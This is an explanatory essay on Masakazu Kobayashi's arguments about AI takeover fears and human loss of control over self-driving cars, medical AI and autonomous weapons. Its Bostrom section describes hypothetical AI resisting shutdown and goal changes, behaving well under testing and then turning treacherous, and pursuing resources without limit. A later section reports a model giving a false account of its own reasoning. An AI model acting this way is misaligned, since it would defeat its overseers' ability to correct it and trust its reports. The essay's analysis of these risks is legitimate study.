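# Masakazu Kobayashi on whether AI is humanity's enemy and on human control of AI

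## Kobayashi, his books and the warnings of 2014–2015

Masakazu Kobayashi (小林雅一) is a Japanese technology writer and a research fellow at the research institute of KDDI, a large Japanese telecommunications company. He writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers, and in the subtitle of a 2015 book he asked whether AI is the enemy of humanity. Several famous scientists and businessmen had just told the public that it might be. In a 2017 book, Kobayashi answered that a takeover by machines is too far off to worry about now, and that the present danger is people giving up control of machines on which their lives depend.

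Kobayashi came to the subject through industry and publishing. The biographical note in *人工知能の近未来* (2015), a set of five expert interviews from the Tokyo policy institute NIRA, lists a degree from the University of Tokyo's Faculty of Science and a master's from the same university. He then worked for the electronics maker Toshiba, the publisher Nikkei BP and Yomiuri America, taught part-time at Keio University's institute for media and communication research, and took up the KDDI post in 2006. He observes AI but does not build it, though he later held the same thing against two of the people whose warnings he discounted.

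The earliest book in that note with AI in its title is *クラウドからAIへ* ("From the Cloud to AI"), from 2013. The book with the question is *AIの衝撃* ("The Impact of AI"), which Kodansha published in 2015 in its Gendai Shinsho series of small paperbacks. It was out by August, when NIRA listed it. In 2017 Shueisha published *AIが人間を殺す日* ("The Day AI Kills People"). Its first chapter separates true claims about an AI threat from false ones. The next three cover self-driving cars, medical AI and autonomous weapons, and a fifth covers what Kobayashi calls the trap of super-automation, meaning automation that takes over the control of a machine as well as its power and routine work.

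Kobayashi's views discussed below come from two texts. The first is his 2015 interview, also available in English in NIRA's *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The second is his 2017 book, in the partial Korean translation by 文 (2018) in *AI가 인간을 해치는 날*, a master's thesis that covers the introduction, the first chapter and part of the second. The question comes from his 2015 book, but the 2017 book answers it more fully.

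In the interview Kobayashi explained why the question had come up. Research on AI began in the 1950s, ran into the limits of its early methods and stagnated from the late 1980s. It revived around 2006, he said, when researchers brought in findings from brain science and developed deep learning. The method is called "deep" because its network has many layers, according to the preface to a 2015 Japanese book on the subject from the science publisher 近代科学社. Such a network learns from data, whereas older systems followed rules that engineers had written by hand. Deep learning made machines much better at recognising images and speech.

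In the preface to a March 2015 textbook, 岡谷 (2015) wrote that everyone had by then heard of deep learning's high performance, but that theory had not caught up. Researchers could not convincingly explain why many layers help, and when a network failed on a problem, they could not tell what had gone wrong. This opacity had become one of Kobayashi's main worries by 2017, but the public argument in 2014 and 2015 was about something much larger.

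### The warnings

For years, the idea that AI might threaten the human species stayed mainly within science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts", according to *Our Final Invention*, a Scientific American blog post on James Barrat's 2013 book of that name. Within about a year, the idea had reached a wider audience.

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published an article by the Cambridge cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They were responding to the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, and feared that audiences would dismiss highly intelligent machines as fiction. Creating AI, they wrote, would be the biggest event in human history, and it might also be the last unless people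 learned to avoid the risks. They argued that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. Their short-term concerns included weapons that select their own targets, a danger Kobayashi also picked out when NIRA interviewed him a year later.

Hawking gave a starker warning on 2 December 2014, when the BBC asked him about his new speech software, which used a simple kind of AI to predict his next word. He said that primitive forms of AI were useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes this line alongside similar ones from the same period. Hawking argued that such a machine could redesign itself faster and faster, while biological evolution would hold people back. Sceptics replied before the end of the month.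 The subtitle of spiked's *The robots are not taking over* (2014) said that Hawking might be scared, but that AI would help.

On 2 August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter. He added that people needed to be "super careful" with AI, which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At an MIT symposium on 24 October he called AI probably the biggest threat to human existence, compared developing it to summoning a demon, and said he was increasingly inclined to support regulatory oversight. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he too was concerned about superintelligence.

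The open letter of January 2015 is calmer in tone, and its signatories included many people who worked on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tegmark had helped to found, published it in the second week of the month, after a conference in Puerto Rico. Hawking, Musk and Russell signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. The signatories expected great benefits from AI and asked for more research on making it "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that AI systems should do what people want them to do. An attached list of research priorities treated control as an engineering problem of whether people can still fix a system they have built wrong. The same list covered self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, two of the three fields to which Kobayashi gave chapters in 2017.

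Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made his forecast before the others. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the "singularity" would come in 2045. After that point, machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence and change would become hard to foresee. Kurzweil got the date by extending the exponential growth of computing power. He expected machines to reach the human level by 2029, and the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He welcomed the prospect because he thought people would merge with their machines and share in the gain.

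In Japan the prediction became known as the "2045 problem". NIRA's editor, introducing the 2015 interviews, wrote that the idea of AI overtaking human intelligence in that year had set off an international debate, with some people proclaiming a new era and others the end of humanity. 公文 and 羽木 (2016), in *AIをどう見るか*, defined the singularity simply as the arrival of machines with overwhelmingly superhuman intelligence. In Kobayashi's fuller version, from 文's translation of the 2017 book, the processing power of computers passes the human intellect around 2045, AI in time acquires consciousness and feelings, and in some remote future AI and robots rule over people and threaten their survival. Kobayashi adds, fairly, that Kurzweil did not say all this at the start and that the story grew as people retold it.

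Kobayashi treats the singularity as part of the "AI threat argument" (AI脅威論), a term he also uses for forecasts that machines will take people's jobs. Such a broad label can obscure how much the warnings differed. Kurzweil made a hopeful forecast. Musk gave no reasons in his tweet and referred readers to a book for them.

### Bostrom's argument

That book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, came out in July 2014. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves. The case for expecting trouble from a superintelligence has several steps, and each needs its own defence.

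Bostrom's argument begins with the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He can answer the objection that a really intelligent being would see that some goals are stupid. Even if there are moral truths and the machine works them out, knowing them need not make it act on them. A chess program that fully understood its opponent's disappointment would still play to win. This step shows only that a superintelligence with an alien goal is possible, not how likely engineers are to build one.

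Very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. A system that has been switched off makes no further progress towards its goal, so with almost any goal it has a reason to prevent being switched off. It also has a reason to resist being given a new goal, because it ranks its actions by the goal it has now. More computing power, better technology and more raw material help with nearly every goal. Planning therefore produces a drive for survival and resources even if nobody programs one in.

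Then there is speed. Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's level of intelligence, O is the "optimization power", or the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and R is the "recalcitrance", or how strongly the system resists improvement. While human engineers do the work, O grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O rises with I. If R then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R instead rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a steady rate. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on R, about which there was little evidence in 2014. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, from moderate ones, lasting months or years, and fast ones, lasting days or even minutes. He thought a slow takeoff the least likely. In a fast one,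 people would have no time to notice a mistake, agree on what to do and do it.

Testing in advance may not help much either. If a system is still weak but can predict how its makers will react, behaving well serves whatever goals it has, because they would shut it down or alter it if it behaved badly. Its good behaviour in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence of what it will do once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls a switch to bad behaviour at that point the "treacherous turn".

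Bostrom's best-known illustration involves paperclips, and its modest version is the more instructive. Suppose the owners of a factory give a superintelligent system the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the system should stop, but it cannot be perfectly certain that it has succeeded, because a sensor may be faulty or it may have miscounted. Suppose it puts the chance of success at 99.99 per cent. A second inspection would raise that to 99.999 per cent, and a better-equipped third would raise it again. The goal gives the system no reason to save steel, electricity or land, so further inspections, instruments and computers are always worthwhile. If the owners try to switch it off, they lower the chance of a confirmed million, so the plan that scores highest is one in which they fail. The owners could instead tell the system to stop at 95 per cent. Bostrom notes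 that this might not work, because a plan to take over everything also clears 95 per cent and the instruction does not rule it out.

That story involves no malice, though the word "enemy" in Kobayashi's subtitle suggests hostility. In the Japanese debate of the time, Masahiko Tsukamoto, an engineer at Kobe University whom NIRA interviewed alongside Kobayashi, thought that AI might become malevolent. Bostrom's argument would hold even if that were impossible. It doesn't require consciousness either, only a system that picks actions by their expected results, so it doesn't need the feelings that figure in Kobayashi's summary of the singularity. It also doesn't depend on a date. Bostrom reports surveys in which the median expert estimate gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, but changing that to 2140 would not affect any step of the argument. It would make the problem less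 urgent, and the urgency is mostly what Kobayashi disputed in 2017.

Yutaka Matsuo, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Tokyo and another of the 2015 interviewees, told NIRA that AI is by nature a subsystem of human society, in that people set a goal and the AI finds a good way to reach it. He offered this as a reason not to worry. But his description also fits the paperclip factory, where the AI pursues a goal that people gave it, so he seems to have come closer to the real point of disagreement without meaning to.

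## Why he does not treat a machine takeover as a present threat

Kobayashi argues against the fear of a machine takeover in a few pages of the first chapter of his 2017 book. He argues against Kurzweil, Hawking and Musk there, but doesn't name Bostrom. Before turning to them, he discusses a more modest fear, that AI will take people's jobs. In that discussion he explains what he thinks AI can do, and much of his confidence that a takeover isn't a present threat depends on that explanation.

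### What AI could do in 2017

The job forecasts came from researchers at Oxford University in 2013 and the Nomura Research Institute in 2015. By Kobayashi's account in 文's translation, they examined 600 to 700 occupations and predicted that machines would take about half of them within ten to twenty years. He found some entries absurd. He objected that barbers and carpenters need skilled hands and have to deal with customers, and he doubted that anyone would want to wear what a robot fashion model was wearing. He also cited the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency, as recent evidence that humanoid workers are very hard to build.

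He accepted other entries. Fund managers, loan officers, radiologists and drivers were all at risk, he thought, because much of their work is pattern recognition, or finding regularities in images, sound or data. A radiologist searches scans for possible tumours, and a loan officer checks a borrower's card payments for signs of a coming default. He wrote that AI already seemed to have overtaken people at this kind of work, but that it was doing well at no other kind, whatever the press said. People also bring insight, empathy and communication to their jobs, mostly without noticing. He thought AI might acquire those abilities one day, but expected this to take several decades or longer.

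Many specialists agreed with him about AI's limits. Noriko Arai, who directed a project to develop an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination, told NIRA in 2015 that her system scored about average in mock papers. With the right choice of subjects, it had an 80 per cent chance of getting into 80 per cent of Japan's private universities. But she regarded deep learning as a statistical technique that would never lead to an understanding of meaning. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared the fear of superintelligence to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives would soon follow.

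The weak point in Kobayashi's argument is how much he had to count as pattern recognition. Later in the same chapter he explains AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. It learned which arrangements of black and white stones favour which side from a huge stock of recorded games and from games against itself. It then chose moves that shifted the arrangement in its favour. Kobayashi calls this pattern recognition too, and adds that human masters probably do much the same thing. He may well be right, but if pattern recognition includes a champion's judgement at Go, it covers more than a small part of human thought, and it is hard to be sure that it excludes insight or planning. Kobayashi was describing what had worked so far, and he gave no reason why AI should not go further.

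The argument also doesn't address Bostrom's claim that keeping a highly intelligent system safe is hard enough to justify serious research now, even if nobody can build one for decades. Bostrom could accept all the limits of present AI and still make this claim. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, complained of newspaper articles that tried to refute Musk and Gates by pointing to those limits.

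### The people who gave the warnings

Kobayashi calls Kurzweil a bit of an eccentric, and thinks the public would have paid much less attention if Kurzweil had been alone in making the forecast. He also complains that the forecast grew as people retold it. This complaint has some merit. Matsuda (2014), in *2045 年問題*, a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, reported that Kurzweil expected AI to become conscious around 2029, sixteen years before the singularity. In Kobayashi's version, AI becomes conscious at some unspecified time after the singularity.

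But some of the gloom came from Kurzweil himself. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, notes that Kurzweil has expressed serious concern about superintelligence as an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilisation. Torres was replying to Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had argued that a machine without emotions would pose no threat. Torres answered that a bulldozer has no feelings either, yet it will still wreck a city if somebody wedges the throttle open with a shoe. The story Kobayashi was answering does include feelings, which makes it easier to place in the remote future than Bostrom's argument.

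Kobayashi is harder on Hawking and Musk. He writes that it may be presumptuous to contradict such famous people, but that neither is an AI specialist. He doubts that either knows much about how AI systems work inside, so he questions how they could tell where the technology was heading. He suggests that they may have wanted to attract attention with a shocking prediction.

His point about expertise is fair but limited. A cosmologist has no special knowledge of neural networks, and nobody should believe in a coming catastrophe just because Hawking did. But Russell, who is an AI specialist, put his name to a newspaper article with Hawking in 2014. Russell later wrote another article with Allan Dafoe of Yale, and Undark gives its title as "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence".

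Kobayashi could also have found specialists in Japan. Two years before his book, 塚本 (2015), in *人類とICTの未来*, introduced a special feature on the singularity in the magazine of Japan's Information Processing Society. This is Masahiko Tsukamoto, the Kobe engineer who told NIRA that AI might turn malevolent. He wrote that most people have imagined computers overtaking human intelligence, but they tend to overlook what happens once that intelligence starts advancing science and technology itself. If the overtaking is possible, he thought, explosive progress necessarily follows. "Necessarily" is too strong, since the research might also get harder as it advances, but Tsukamoto, a computer scientist, did give a reason for his view.

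More specialists joined them later, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. In 2023 both signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio had previously disagreed. Brundage quotes him from January 2015, when he suspected that AI research might one day run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. He said this might also explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. He added that nobody knew enough to make more than an informed guess.

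The specialists disagree. Ng and Brooks were sceptics, and Matsuo told NIRA that he found it hard to imagine one AI creating another. Equally good credentials on both sides can't settle the matter, so one has to look at their reasons. Kobayashi says very little in his chapter about the reasons on the other side.

The remark about attention is weaker still. Kobayashi offers no evidence for it, and there is some against it. According to Brundage, Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million was to go towards a centre led by Bostrom. A donation can also buy publicity. But a person's motives don't show that he is wrong, and if they counted, Ng's would count too. Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu when he made the remark about Mars that Kobayashi quotes, so he had a commercial interest in a public that felt relaxed about AI. Kobayashi introduces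 him only as a Stanford professor and a leading figure in deep learning.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Kobayashi writes that nobody can rule out something like the singularity, and that such an age may really come in the distant future, though later than the loss of jobs. He quotes Ng, who said that worrying about AI destroying humanity is like worrying now about a population explosion on Mars. Kobayashi explains that people may one day move to Mars, but it would take hundreds of years more for the planet to become overcrowded. In the same way, he writes, AI may one day harm people or rule over them, but that day is so far off that the problem is unrealistic for anyone living now.

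The comparison is funny and easy to remember, which no doubt helped it spread. It works only if the danger is remote and people can safely leave a remote danger alone. Kobayashi argues that the danger is remote, but he assumes the second point without arguing for it.

If a danger is 50 years away and preparing for it takes 10 years, people can wait 40 years before starting, but if preparing takes 50 years, they need to start today. Kobayashi gives a rough idea of how far away the danger is but doesn't say how long preparation would take. Overpopulation on Mars would need little advance preparation, because settlers could watch their numbers rise and build more housing as they went. Bostrom thought that preparing for AI might take a long time and that the warning might be short or misleading.

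Russell made a similar reply in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He had a point, since several well-funded companies, including DeepMind, were trying to build AI with general intelligence in 2015, while nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars.

In a preface that Undark quotes, Bostrom said he was not predicting when a breakthrough would come. In Japan, Hori (2015), in *How should we advance the research and development of AI*, declined to discuss whether the singularity was possible and instead proposed principles for the design of AI research.

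A defender of Kobayashi could answer that early preparation is often wasted. Researchers in 2017 did not know what kind of machine they would have to control, and safety work on the wrong kind might be of little use. The philosopher Luciano Floridi went further, calling the whole concern "irresponsibly distracting" because it drew attention away from present problems. Undark's writer, Robert Hart, replied that nobody had produced evidence of such a distraction. He pointed to a new Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, founded with $13 million. A sister organisation concerned with existential risk had secured most of that money. This single example is thin evidence, but Floridi offered less in the passages Hart quotes.

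Better objections to Bostrom were available in 2014, and they dealt with how an AI would get out of control. Brundage reports two of them. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks with the help of many separate tools. If so, there is no one place to improve it, and no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace questioned the link between effort and progress that Bostrom's fraction depends on. Using funding as a measure of effort, she found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them. Unlike the Mars comparison, both objections would still apply if human-level AI arrived next year.

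### The pace of AI since 2017

Kobayashi's estimate of several decades or more now looks too long. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the best models at about an hour and estimated that the figure had been doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Growth then outpaced that trend. METR's estimates reached several hours within a year and have risen further since.

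These are largely software tasks, so they don't test empathy or skill with customers, which are on Kobayashi's list of human abilities. But a job that takes a skilled programmer several hours requires planning, spotting one's own mistakes and changing approach. "Pattern recognition" in his 2017 sense no longer describes what AI is good at, unless one broadens the term to cover most intellectual work.

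Forecasters disagree about how soon AI might surpass people. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The group has since revised its dates, so the exact year does not deserve much weight. The researcher Ege Erdil is well known for expecting this to take longer.

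If the slower forecasters are right and full automation takes until 2040, it would still arrive only 23 years after Kobayashi's book came out. That is at the near end of "several decades" and far short of the centuries that the Mars comparison suggests. Most people who read the book in 2017 could expect to be alive then.

Very capable AI is only one of the things a takeover would require. The systems would also have to pursue goals that conflict with people's, and people would have to fail to notice in time or be unable to stop them. METR's task lengths don't measure any of this. As the subtitle of Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) puts it, anyone can picture a disaster, but events would have to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" to bring one about. Bostrom would reply that one failure may be enough if the system is powerful and the failure comes early. Kobayashi's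 timetable could not have settled this dispute even if it had been right, because the dispute is about how AI systems behave and how well people can correct them.

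## The danger he takes seriously: people giving up control

Kobayashi says the real threat of AI is close at hand and does not require superintelligence. People are handing control of cars, medical treatment and weapons to machines, and he doubts they will be able to step in when something goes wrong. In the introduction to his 2017 book, he writes that it may be impossible for people to control AI this powerful.

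### From steam engines to steering wheels

Kobayashi begins with three industrial revolutions, driven first by steam, then by electric motors and assembly lines, and then by computers and industrial robots. These automated the power that moves machines and much routine work, but people kept control. A driver still steers a car with a petrol engine, and a factory robot repeats movements that engineers have programmed. In the fourth revolution, which he thinks AI has begun, machines take over control as well. He calls this super-automation. He also uses the specialists' phrase "human out of the loop", meaning that the machine decides and acts with no person in control. A person who takes part in the decisions, or who can take control back, is "in the loop".

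This history is too simple. James Watt fitted his steam engines with a governor, a pair of spinning weights that automatically adjusted the steam valve to keep the speed steady. In Kobe, the Port Liner has carried passengers without a driver since 1981. But that train has its own elevated track, where engineers could foresee nearly everything that might happen and write a rule for it. Nobody can do that for a city street, so the makers of self-driving cars let their machines learn from data, which leads to the other half of Kobayashi's argument.

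Most people who ride in a car, a fast train or a jet have little idea how it works. Kobayashi thinks society accepted such machines because the scientists and engineers behind them did know. When one broke down, an expert could find and fix the fault, so the machine stayed under human control. With deep learning, even the experts, who can see what goes in and what comes out, may be unable to follow how a system reached its answer. If a car without a steering wheel fails, the passenger can't take over, and an engineer may not be able to explain the failure afterwards.

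### The roadworks problem

Kobayashi accepts that there is a good case for self-driving cars. He cites American research attributing about 94% of crashes to human error, and machines don't drink, doze off or look at their phones. He asks whether the machine is reliable enough to replace the driver, and answers by describing the three kinds of AI in a self-driving car of 2017.

Engineers write some of the car's behaviour as rules, such as stopping at a red light. The car uses statistics to track other traffic, because its sensors are never exact. It predicts a cyclist's position from where the cyclist was a moment ago, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. If the prediction is 15 metres ahead and the radar reading is 14, the car uses a figure in between, closer to whichever is likely to be more accurate. It uses neural networks to recognise objects, for example to tell a pedestrian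 from a dog or a plastic bag blowing across the road.

Now suppose a road crew has dug up the lane. Cones lead traffic across the centre line, and a worker with a flag waves cars through a red light. Human drivers manage this without much thought. The car's statistical software detects the cones and identifies the path beside them as the only way past the hole, but its written rules forbid crossing the centre line and passing a red light. The car can't interpret the worker's flag, which would resolve the conflict, so it gives up driving.

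Kobayashi argues that even if an engineer added a rule about cones, there would always be another case. If the car in front crashes, the only safe move may be across the centre line or even onto the pavement, and nobody can list every such situation beforehand. As evidence, he cites test records that manufacturers gave the Californian authorities. Even in Daimler's cars, he writes, the person on board had to take over at least once every few kilometres.

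One remedy was to keep a person available. In January 2017 Nissan presented a system in which staff at a control centre monitor self-driving cars and remotely steer them past roadworks. Tesla's Autopilot, introduced in October 2015, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. Kobayashi considers both approaches realistic, but there had already been a death by then, and he thought that sharing control with a driver created its own danger.

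### The Tesla crash of May 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran into the side of a lorry that was turning across a Florida highway. The car passed under the trailer, lost its roof and hit a utility pole, and the driver died. Kobayashi expects this to go down in history as the first time an AI's mistaken judgement killed someone.

"Judgement" overstates what the software did. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that the car's software did not identify the lorry and that Tesla had not designed it to identify crossing traffic. Kobayashi also gives the wrong speed. He says the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour, which was the speed limit, but the report found that it was doing 74. Fortune's *NTSB Report Says Tesla Driver Was Speeding in Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2016) had published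 the correct figure within three months of the crash. The driver had chosen that speed himself less than two minutes before the fatal crash.

Kobayashi writes that the driver kept his hands off the wheel and ignored the warning sounds, but the car's data suggest that he responded to the warnings by briefly touching the wheel, then letting go again. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times and sounded a chime six times, but never reached the second, louder chime. The NTSB concluded that detecting hands on the wheel is a poor way to tell whether a driver is paying attention.

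It named two probable causes, the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and attributed the inattention to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage for so long. This fits Kobayashi's main explanation well. He blames the driver for overrating a system he didn't understand, and criticises Tesla for advertising that encouraged drivers to do so.

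His other explanation fits less well. In "mode confusion", control passes back and forth between driver and car until the driver no longer knows which of them is driving. Kobayashi calls it a main cause of Autopilot accidents, and writes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had confirmed this. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the agency's search for a defect, does mention such cases, but it calls them isolated events and lists speeding and distraction beside them. It attributes the Florida crash to at least seven seconds of distraction, during which an attentive driver should have seen the lorry.

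A man who has just raised his cruising speed presumably knows that the car is driving. He trusted it too much, which is harder to fix than confusion about who is in control. A clearer display can show a driver that the car is driving, but it can't keep him alert through hours in which nothing happens.

Kobayashi also reports a figure that counts against his argument. NHTSA found that Tesla's crash rate fell by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The agency counted 86 crashes in which an airbag opened in 64.8 million miles before installation (1.33 per million miles), and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million). NHTSA acknowledged that these totals include all the miles the cars drove, whether or not Autopilot was on.

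A worse problem with the calculation is that, for most of the cars, nobody had recorded the mileage at which Tesla installed the software. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm, sued for the data, obtained them in November 2018, and reported the problem in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). For 14,260 of the cars, NHTSA had counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. In the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The firm had doubts about those data as well, so they don't show that Autosteer caused crashes. NHTSA told the magazine Autocar that it was reviewing the report. Kobayashi could not have known any of this in 2017, but the 40% figure is no longer good evidence for either side.

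### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Better evidence now comes from Waymo, which took over Google's self-driving project in 2016 and runs taxis without drivers. By the company's own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. Waymo has reason to choose a flattering comparison, but only a very large bias could explain so wide a gap. If the analyses are even roughly right, putting people back at the wheel would have caused more injuries. This is the most serious evidence against Kobayashi's view of cars.

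A good average doesn't rule out the kind of failure he described. Suppose a driverless car misreads a row of cones, drives into the closed lane and keeps going. That is usually more dangerous than stopping, as the car in Kobayashi's example does.

Other cars running the same software may then make the same mistake. A drunk driver endangers one stretch of road, but a software fault can endanger people wherever the fleet drives, even if its average crash rate is low. But a regulator can also take a whole fleet off the road with one order, which no authority could do with all its bad drivers. Nobody is in the loop while such a car drives, yet people still control whether it is allowed on the road. Kobayashi's distinction between in and out of the loop leaves little room for this kind of control.

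### Doctors and the black box

Kobayashi contrasts two systems in medicine. IBM built Watson to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and after it beat two champions in 2011, the company loaded it with medical papers and genetic data. He reports that in about 30% of some 1,000 American cancer cases, Watson proposed a treatment the doctors had not thought of. In 2015, doctors in Tokyo tried it on a woman in her sixties whose leukaemia had not improved after six months of treatment. Watson's analysis pointed to a rarer form of the disease. The doctors changed her drugs, and she went home two months later. A tool called WatsonPaths let doctors trace which papers Watson had used and how they led to its advice.

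These were early success stories, and Watson did not live up to them. IBM agreed in 2022 to sell much of its Watson health business. A doctor may be able to follow a machine's reasoning and still find its advice poor.

Kobayashi's example of a black box is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York developed in 2015. By his account, it analyzed the records of about 76,000 patients, including their blood and urine test results, and predicted with astonishing accuracy which of 78 diseases each would get and when. It could not give a reason for any of its predictions.

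The original paper, *Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016), is more modest. The researchers turned each patient's record into a list of 41,072 possible entries, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and tests, and trained a three-layer neural network to compress the list into 500 numbers. During training, they blanked out entries at random and had the network fill the gaps, which taught it what tends to go together in a medical history. A more conventional program then used the 500 numbers to estimate each patient's chance of receiving each diagnosis within a year. The network learned from about 700,000 patients, and the researchers tested the system on a separate group, the 76,214 whom Kobayashi mentions.

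They measured how often the system would rank a patient who later got a disease above one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system would score 1. Deep Patient improved on older methods but was far from perfect. It averaged 0.773, against 0.659 for predictions from the uncompressed records. It scored 0.907 for diabetes with complications and 0.853 for schizophrenia, but below 0.6 for high blood pressure.

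Kobayashi is also wrong about the blood and urine results. Miotto and colleagues left out laboratory test results and counted only how often patients had the tests. They thought this partly explained the poor score for high blood pressure, since doctors screen for it at routine check-ups. This also suggests that some of the successful predictions picked up what a doctor already suspected, because doctors tend to order unusual tests when they suspect something. But Kobayashi is right on the central point. The researchers themselves called the features that such networks learn "not easily interpretable", and suggested adding a tool to show clinicians what each prediction was based on.

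He then asks what a doctor should do when she disagrees with a machine that is usually right. Suppose 90 papers recommend one treatment and 10 recommend another. The majority is probably right, but in medicine the minority sometimes is. If the doctor overrules the machine and her patient dies, people will ask why she rejected advice with such a good record. So she may start to defer to the machine, until it makes the diagnosis and she only signs it. Kobayashi had seen something similar in shogi (Japanese chess), where professionals had begun to treat the software's move as the correct one.

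As an invented example, suppose the machine is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the doctor alone in 80. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, the two together are right in 80 cases, and if she never does, they are right in 90. She improves on 90 only if she can tell which disagreements are the machine's mistakes, and seeing its reasons helps a great deal with that. With a black box, she has little to go on except her own opinion, which is wrong more often than the machine's.

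Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works. Similarly, trials can show that an AI's advice helps patients on average even if nobody understands it, and that may be enough for many uses. But a doctor can't tell from those trials whether a particular patient is an exception.

Research on AI that could explain itself had barely begun when Kobayashi wrote, but it has since come a long way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced some of the steps inside one of Anthropic's language models. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked the model what else to check for. It suggested disturbed vision, and they found that it had internally represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although nobody had mentioned it. When they suppressed that representation,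 the model suggested a different symptom, which is good evidence that the representation was a cause of the original answer.

They also found that a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be false. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. A doctor who asks an AI for its reasons could likewise get a plausible answer that has little to do with how it reached its advice.

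Reading a network directly is hard, partly because many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with methods such as sparse autoencoders, which redescribe the network's activity as a much larger set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one concept. But the doctor in Kobayashi's example needs to know why a great many neurons together produced this advice for this patient. Researchers can now see a fair amount of what happens inside a network, but they can't yet promise an explanation for any given decision. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

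### Weapons that choose their targets

The third field Kobayashi discusses is war. He writes that the American military has lost the technical lead that nuclear weapons and precision-guided missiles once gave it, and that it hopes to regain that lead with AI. His leading example is LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile from Lockheed Martin, which uses pattern recognition to find an enemy warship and destroy it.

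New weapons from the catapult to the nuclear bomb mostly increased how far people could strike and how much they could destroy. Commanders and soldiers still chose the target and decided whether to attack. Kobayashi argues that once a weapon makes those choices, it stops being a tool and becomes a combatant that fights in place of people.

Calling LRASM a "combatant" seems too strong, because a person still decides to launch it. Landmines have long killed without anyone deciding at that moment, so LRASM isn't entirely new in that respect. But a landmine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, while a missile that searches for its own target has to distinguish a warship from a ferry, a judgement people used to make themselves. Kobayashi is more convincing when he says that this is a change in kind.

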